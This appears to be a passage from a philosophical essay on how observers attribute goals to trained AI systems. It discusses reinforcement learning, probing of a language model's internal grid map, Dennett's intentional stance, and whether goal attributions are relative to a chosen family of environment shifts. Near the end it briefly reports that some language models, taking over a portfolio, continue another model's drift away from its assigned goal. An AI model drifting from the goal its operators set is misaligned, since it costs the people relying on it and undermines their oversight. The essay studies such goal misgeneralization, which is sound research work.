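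Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only certain kinds of history produce goals. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with correct ones. It has a function, but its answers never affected which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. In *reinforcement learning*, a system's actions affect what happens to it next, and it learns from rewards that may come much later. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the last action toward

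R + γQ(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. If cheese is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the last step toward the cheese comes to be worth 1, the step before it 0.9 and so on back along the route. The mouse then takes the early steps because of where they lead, which for Butlin is what makes it an agent.

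This gives a good reason to credit some trained systems with goals and not others. But someone could train a second network by the AlexNet method to copy every move of the first mouse. If the copy is perfect, no shift of environment can distinguish the two, yet only one seems to have the right kind of history for a goal.

### Leaving out the new cases

The bigger problem is that a family based on history excludes the situations that made people want a behavioral definition. For example, the CoinRun agent would behave the same way in its training conditions whether its goal was to get the coin or to move right.

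Millikan's method, which looks at what explains the agent's success, would presumably assign it the goal of getting coins, because its reward came from coins. Running past a coin would then be a mistake like the frog's. That may be the right account of what training selected for, but the right-hand end is a better prediction of where the agent will go next.

Defenders of historical theories can reply that these theories were never meant to predict behavior. Many accept that two physically identical creatures could have thoughts about different things because their pasts differ. Critics find this hard to believe in extreme cases. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses creatures with no evolutionary history, which on these theories would seem to have no functions and so no thoughts about anything. By the same reasoning, a network that acquired the CoinRun agent's weights by accident would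 have no goal, although it would run to the right in exactly the same way. It seems possible to accept a historical theory of functions and still need a different account of goals to predict what a system will do.

A more practical version is to test the system under the conditions in which it will be used. These include new situations if the system will meet them. For example, a company that has one model continue another's work would include that situation in the family. But the family then depends on someone's plans, so the attributed goal may change if a customer uses the same model for something else.

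### Looking for the goal inside

Examining a system's internal mechanism could show which shifts are fair tests, based on what the system represents rather than on plans or ancestors. Watching the mouse with policy two doesn't show whether it fails to notice distant cheese or notices it and prefers the corner. If an observer could see that nothing in the mouse's brain registers distant cheese, levels with distant cheese would reveal little about what it wants.

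A system like PlaNet, which has a separate reward model, makes this even easier in principle. The observer could feed the reward model descriptions of a corner without cheese and of cheese outside the corner, and see which gets the higher value, without building either environment.

Most networks have no such labeled part, so researchers train classifiers to find signs of goals in their internal activity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. This definition doesn't use the system's internals, but one of their experiments does.

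In that experiment, they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from one random token in each text and others from every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds by their internal activity, and it still could when the models had trained on different math problems. Xu and Rivera treat learning from one token as similar to pursuing a rare, distant reward, which they associate with goal-directedness. The classifier seems to detect something about how a model was trained, but the connection to goals depends on that analogy, and the result doesn't indicate what any model's goal is.

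### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for more specific representations in GPT-OSS-20B, which they had tested on grid navigation. Its behavior was puzzling because rotating or reflecting the grid made no difference, but a useless key sometimes drew it off course. These detours were rare, and 97.2% of the model's moves in the first set of grids with that key were optimal. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

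They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Each probe received the activity from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall or empty. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time. It did best on the 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, where a simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1%. The better probe identified between 83% and 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but often labeled neighboring cells as goals too. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two cells on average, even on the largest grids. The model therefore seems to have a rough map of the grid that is more reliable about the goal than about the walls.

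The researchers used these maps to test whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it believed. They compared each move the agent made with the best move on the decoded map. The last column of the table shows how many of the agent's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
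|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves fit the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a promising way to separate the two, but the map explains least where the agent makes the most mistakes. On the more open grids, some wrong moves may also fit the map by chance, because two moves are often equally good there and a slightly misplaced goal in the map can easily make a wrong move look right.

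The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map at nearly every density. When the researchers considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal at once, they got a better fit than with the real grid, which they take as a sign that the agent plans under uncertainty. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, which would improve the fit even if the agent had no such uncertainty.

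Other probes were used to predict the agent's next ten moves. The best type got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here because a route often continues in the same direction for several moves. For longer sequences, the probes did better with activity from before the reasoning. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall layout to the next move.

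Finally, they replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing the activity in every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. Replacing it in one layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, had no effect, so these experiments don't show that the agent uses the information there to choose its moves.

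### What it takes to read a goal

Calling one of these representations a goal involves assumptions about shifts. If the goal square had always been in the top-right corner, a probe for "goal" could have learned to detect the corner. Arghal and colleagues avoided this by training the probes on grids with the goal in many places, so they had already chosen a shift family.

The probes had labels for the agent, the goal and walls, but not for keys, so they could not have shown whether the model represented the useless key as something to pursue. The "goal" label only meant the square that the researchers had told the agent to reach. A model asked to describe the grid would presumably represent that square too, without trying to reach it. To show that a representation works as a goal, someone would have to change it and see the agent head somewhere else, in enough different grids to rule out other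 explanations.

A defender of the mechanistic approach can accept all this and reply that every measurement requires some variation, and that interpreting a representation may require much less than testing a goal by behavior alone. Once researchers had found the part of a network that sets its destination, they could read that part in situations too dangerous or expensive to stage.

This would work only if the representation kept its meaning in those situations. A probe trained on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares may be inaccurate on a 40 by 40 grid, and a reward model may give arbitrary values to scenes unlike any in its training data. Researchers can check this in a few of the new situations by comparing their readings of the system's internals with its behavior.

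## Leaving the choice to the observer

Simplicity, history and internal mechanism can each guide the choice of a shift family, but the observer still has to decide which language, which part of the system's past or which grids to start from. One response is that no family is privileged. On this view, "the mouse's goal is the corner" is incomplete, like "the passenger is moving at 5 km/h" without a reference frame. The observer has to specify the family of changes, the candidate goals and the tolerance, and the completed statement is then true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. For example, the mouse with policy one does reach the corner in all 25 levels with the cheese in different cells, and it does get stuck below the wall.

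### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues defend a general version of this view. They start from a common account of agency with four conditions: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires making a commitment first, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

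The boundary between a system and its surroundings is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. An observer could likewise draw an AI agent's boundary around its whole neural network and random number generator, or around only the last few layers. To decide whether a system is the source of its own actions, the observer needs a set of causal variables, and Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that their results depend on that set.

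Abel and colleagues argue that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and any behavior maximizes a constant reward. Calling some goals meaningful and others not therefore requires an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals or useful explanations. They conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

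The argument shows that an observer needs some principle for choosing a family of distribution shifts. Someone who believes in a privileged family can accept this and say that one principle is correct. To show that the choice is arbitrary, the argument would also have to show that no principle is better than its rivals.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°, which an observer can describe as having that goal. Suppose its dial no longer does anything. If the dial happens to point to 20° and only the weather changes, "keep the room at 20°" and "keep the room at the temperature on the dial" both fit. If someone also turns the dial, only "keep the room at 20°" still fits. The owner calls the thermostat broken because they wanted it to follow the dial. Abel and colleagues don't list the shift family as a separate commitment, but here it helps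 to determine which goal the thermostat has.

Their argument about adaptivity builds on Zadeh's remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. It concerns a policy that assigns one action to each input. If any change in output counts as adapting, the policy adapts whenever a new input leads to a new action, but it never adapts if adapting means responding differently to the same input. The choice of definition matters to someone who wants to know whether a system will learn from its mistakes, even though people who use different definitions can agree about everything the policy does.

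Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a reference frame mathematically or formally prove that agency depends on one. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be one.

### What the intentional stance gains

That suggestion comes from Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes the intentional stance as a strategy for prediction. The observer treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. An observer can do this with anything, and could say that a lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that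 it would and could choose its beliefs and desires to match.

Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is objective. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If the Martians don't see that countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. The other ways of placing the order form a small shift family.

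In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a set of pictures made of 900 dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few enough errors, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer.

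The same test works on the mouse with policy two, which goes to the cheese if it is within two steps and otherwise to the corner. Leaving out the level with the cheese in the corner, there are 24 levels, so a list of where the mouse ends up takes 24 bits. "The corner, with these six exceptions" takes about 22 bits: 5 for the number of exceptions and 17 to specify which levels they are. "The cheese if it is within some distance, otherwise the corner" takes about 3 bits to specify the distance. (These figures leave out the bits needed to state the goals themselves, which would matter in an example this small.) Both descriptions are shorter than the list, the second by far more.

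Dennett accepts that several patterns in the same data can be real. In his example, Jones uses a simple pattern to bet on the next dot and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich, and Jones may do better because he can place more bets.

The same could happen with two interpretations of a person. Brown predicts that a woman named Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks that if both have good records overall and neither can improve by studying his failures, there may be no deeper fact about whose account gives Ella's real beliefs. This is harder to accept than the example with dots, because anyone who cares about Ella would give that one prediction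 far more weight than a hundred predictions about dinner. But Dennett could reply that this is a reason to prefer Brown's account, not a deeper fact about Ella's mind.

### Several goals for one complete record

Even a complete record of what a system would do may fit several goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for a *teleo-environment*, which combines the world the system supposedly believes it is in with a signal for success. A teleo-environment is an acceptable interpretation if no other policy would be more likely than the system's to succeed at least once in that world. The system never sees the signal, so it may keep trying after it has succeeded.

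Suppose a mouse opens the left door when it sees a light and the right door when it hears a buzzer, and never finds out what is behind either door. At least two interpretations fit everything the mouse would ever do. It could want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left after the light and on the right after the buzzer, or it could want to avoid cheese and believe the reverse.

New experience doesn't force the theorist to give up either interpretation. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, the rest of the policy remains optimal for an updated version of it. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that success hasn't happened yet, because if it has, nothing the system does now makes any difference. (This can fail for systems with limited memory.)

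Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), shows how to construct an interpretation for any deterministic policy, meaning one that never acts at random. In the imagined world, any departure from the policy makes later success impossible. Suppose the mouse has a ½ chance of success at each step as long as it has followed its policy so far. If it always follows the policy, its chance of success within n steps is 1 − (½)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. That chance never exceeds ¾ if the mouse first departs from the policy on the third step. If every cue can occur at every step, the original policy is the only optimal one.

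No goal singles out a coin-tossing mouse in this way, because at least one of the fixed policies it mixes would do just as well. But this also depends on which policies the observer compares. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple form, the driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Tossing a coin at each exit is the best policy for drivers without memory, with a ¼ chance of success. If the observer also considers drivers with memory, tossing a coin is clearly a mistake, because a driver who remembers passing the first exit can always take the second.

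In the maze examples, more than one goal fit because the family of shifts was too narrow to show what the mouse would do elsewhere. Here the observer already knows what the mouse would do after any cue, but two interpretations fit because the observer can choose both the mouse's goal and its beliefs. An observer who requires those beliefs to be true can rule out one interpretation by looking behind the doors. But people and animals have false beliefs, so this requirement would sometimes give the wrong goal.

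McGregor and colleagues doubt that it will often be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does. They admit that their framework can't yet rank interpretations by how natural they are. They also suggest that the framework challenges methods like Orseau and colleagues', which try to tell agents from other systems by their behavior, because even a lookup table is uniquely optimal for something.

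### No cheese, and finer kinds of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one kind of example they use, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so all routes are equally good for getting it, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. In a variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

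In these examples, the observer has chosen a shift family in which nothing the mouse does makes a difference. The observer can fix this by adding levels with cheese that the mouse might reach or miss. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that this class of problem is technical and could easily be addressed.

Their other examples concern *granularity*, or how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want to eat the cheese or to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. In general, it is hard to tell whether a system is pursuing a given goal or the same goal with one more condition. For instance, a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes.

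Most of these questions are about which candidate goals to include, but many also suggest a test. The table sorts their examples by what the observer has to decide.

| Example | What the observer has to decide | Could a changed environment help? |
|---|---|---|
| No cheese in the grid | Shift family | Yes, add cheese |
| A black hole in both directions | Shift family | Yes, make one direction safe |
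| Would the mouse chase a replacement, or cheese in another grid? | Shift family | Yes, these are tests already |
| Cheese, or an end to hunger? | Description of the goal | Yes, feed the mouse something else first |
| Winning, or winning quickly? | Description of the goal | Yes, watch the player after the time has passed |
| Does owning the cheese legally count as obtaining it? | Description of the goal | Only after deciding what "obtain" means |
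| An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star, or to Venus? | Description of the goal | No, they are the same planet |

Adding finer candidate goals therefore usually means adding environments that can separate them. The astronaut is an exception, because no arrangement of the planets could take her to one and not the other, although she might say she wanted only one. McGregor and colleagues mention that their framework has a similar limit. It doesn't distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the square of the number is 49, although someone can hold the first without ever having thought of the second.

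Rajcic and Søgaard's examples show that an observer has to choose a framework. But the measurement could still be objective, in the sense that two people with the same framework and evidence should get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this more modest position. They don't call the existing measures fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to state the assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

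### Is a relative goal an arbitrary one?

A passenger's velocity is relative to a frame of reference, such as the train or the platform, but nobody can make it up. A critic can therefore accept that goals are relative but deny that this makes them arbitrary or subjective.

A relativist can agree, because Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, not the result once someone has chosen it. But the comparison is imperfect. Anyone who knows the passenger's speed in the carriage and the train's speed can calculate the passenger's speed relative to the platform. Attributed goals don't convert in this way. A mouse with policy two and a mouse that always seeks cheese both have the goal "cheese" when the cheese is nearby. We couldn't work out from this that only one of them will go to the corner when the cheese is distant, even with a full description of the levels where it is.

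The relativist's best answer is that converting an attribution from one family of shifts to another has to start from the policy. Someone who knows the whole policy can calculate which goals fit it in any family, so every attribution describes the same underlying behavior. This seems right, but it means that an attribution from one family contains much less information about other families than the comparison with velocity suggests.

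Dennett objected to a similar comparison by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who likened rival accounts of a person's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and these readings never lead to different predictions, whereas Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella do. Goal attributions fall between these two cases. "Cheese, in levels with nearby cheese" and "the corner, in levels with distant cheese" don't conflict, but they do if an observer drops the qualifications and uses each to predict what the mouse will do in every level.

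Physics also gives a reason to treat many frames alike, because the laws of motion have the same form in all frames that move at constant velocity relative to one another. Nobody has proved anything comparable for shift families. Someone who believes that one family is privileged can therefore object that relativists who make this comparison are assuming what they need to show. The relativists can reply that it is up to the believer to explain why that family is special.

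### Useful for predicting what?

Dennett's test gives the observer a reason to reject goals that predict badly, but someone still has to choose which future cases the goal should predict. The conditional goal gives the shortest description of the mouse with policy two over all 24 levels. Over just the 18 levels with distant cheese, "the corner" is shorter because it needs no exceptions and no condition. Jones and Brown didn't face this choice because they both bet on the next dot in one series.

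A relativist can readily accept this, since it means that predictive usefulness also depends on a family. But then usefulness cannot provide an independent way to choose a family. It can help an observer choose among goals once they have decided which cases they want to predict.

Dennett gives a reason to think the choice matters less for complicated systems. The control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties it to temperature. If engineers gave it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear complaints and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would be harder to find another job it could do without changes. In a note, Dennett credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with comparing this to code-breaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

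This is a good reason to expect fewer rival interpretations of a person than of a thermostat. But a longer message helps only if the two solutions disagree about some of the added text. The CoinRun agents, for example, trained on many levels, but none of those levels separated "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end". The shivering people and fuel dealers help, as moving the coin does, because they add cases where the rival interpretations would require different behavior.

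### Someone has to rely on the system

People use a system in particular environments, and what it does there doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. For example, a company might want one language model to take over a stock portfolio from another that has drifted away from its assigned goal. Menon and colleagues found that some models continue the drift, and any money the company loses as a result is lost whether or not an observer describes the situation as abnormal.

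The relativist can accept all of this. How a system behaves in a given environment is a fact, and only the goal inferred from that behavior depends on the observer. The company's plans also provide a family of distribution shifts, and if a second company's plans lead to a different goal, both attributions can be right.

This reply leaves the relativist with an awkward case. Suppose a seller tests the mouse with policy two only on nearby cheese and advertises it as a cheese-seeker. The claim is true for the seller's family of shifts but misleads a buyer whose cheese is far away. A relativist can still criticize the seller for not stating the family or for using one that is irrelevant to the buyer. But then they have to accept that some families are wrong for a given purpose. They can still say that no family is right for every purpose, but this leaves the observer much less choice than the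 word "arbitrary" suggests.

Often the user doesn't know which environments will come up. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching agents in realistic simulations, with other agents present, without trying to attribute goals at all. They acknowledge the objection that people will keep changing how they use such agents, so a useful simulation would have to predict those changes. Observers who don't attribute goals therefore still have to choose environments. They also lose a useful guide, since a goal at least suggests what to expect in a case that nobody simulated.

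### Goals that survive many families

Some of the appeal of a privileged family might survive in the weaker claim that a goal is more real if it fits across many families chosen for different reasons. A biologist might test an animal in its natural habitat, a psychologist might devalue its food, and an engineer might reverse the effects of its actions. If the same goal fits every time, it is unlikely to be just a product of one tester's choices. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggested that true goals might predict behavior across many shifts.

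One difficulty is how to count families. The mouse with policy one reaches the corner when the cheese moves, when its starting cell changes and when each step carries it two cells, but not when there is a wall above the starting cell. "The corner" survives three of four families, or 75%. But the mouse's route has eight steps, and a wall across any of them would stop it. If each position of the wall counts as its own family, the goal survives only three of 11, or 27%, although nothing about the mouse has changed.

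Requiring families to be independently motivated should prevent this, since all eight walls test the same thing. But the testers' reasons don't reliably show whether the families are independent. Two people with unrelated reasons might both build mazes with the cheese in the corner, perhaps because that is the obvious place for it.

One could instead measure independence by testing many systems. Two families would count as independent if surviving one made a goal no more likely to survive the other. This would require a population like Brown and Young's maze agents. The results would depend on which systems were in the population, because walls and reversed controls might defeat the same simple networks but different sophisticated ones. Even so, this seems better than relying on one person's sense of which tests are alike, because other researchers can inspect and repeat the choice of population.

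Survival also can't be the only standard. A constant reward survives every family of shifts, and a conditional goal can survive one more family each time someone adds a condition. An observer who ranks goals by survival therefore has to penalize complicated goals and decide how many extra conditions to accept for surviving one more family.

A goal that survives every family another goal survives, and at least one more, is more robust however anyone weighs the families. For the mouse with policy two, the conditional goal is more robust in this sense than "cheese", which fits only when the cheese is nearby or on the mouse's route, and "the corner", which fits only when the cheese is more than two steps away. Those two can't be ranked against each other this way. A new family can undo such a ranking. If the mouse went to the corner when a wall blocked its way to nearby cheese, instead of going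 around the wall, "the corner" would survive a test that the conditional goal failed, and comparing the two would again require weights.
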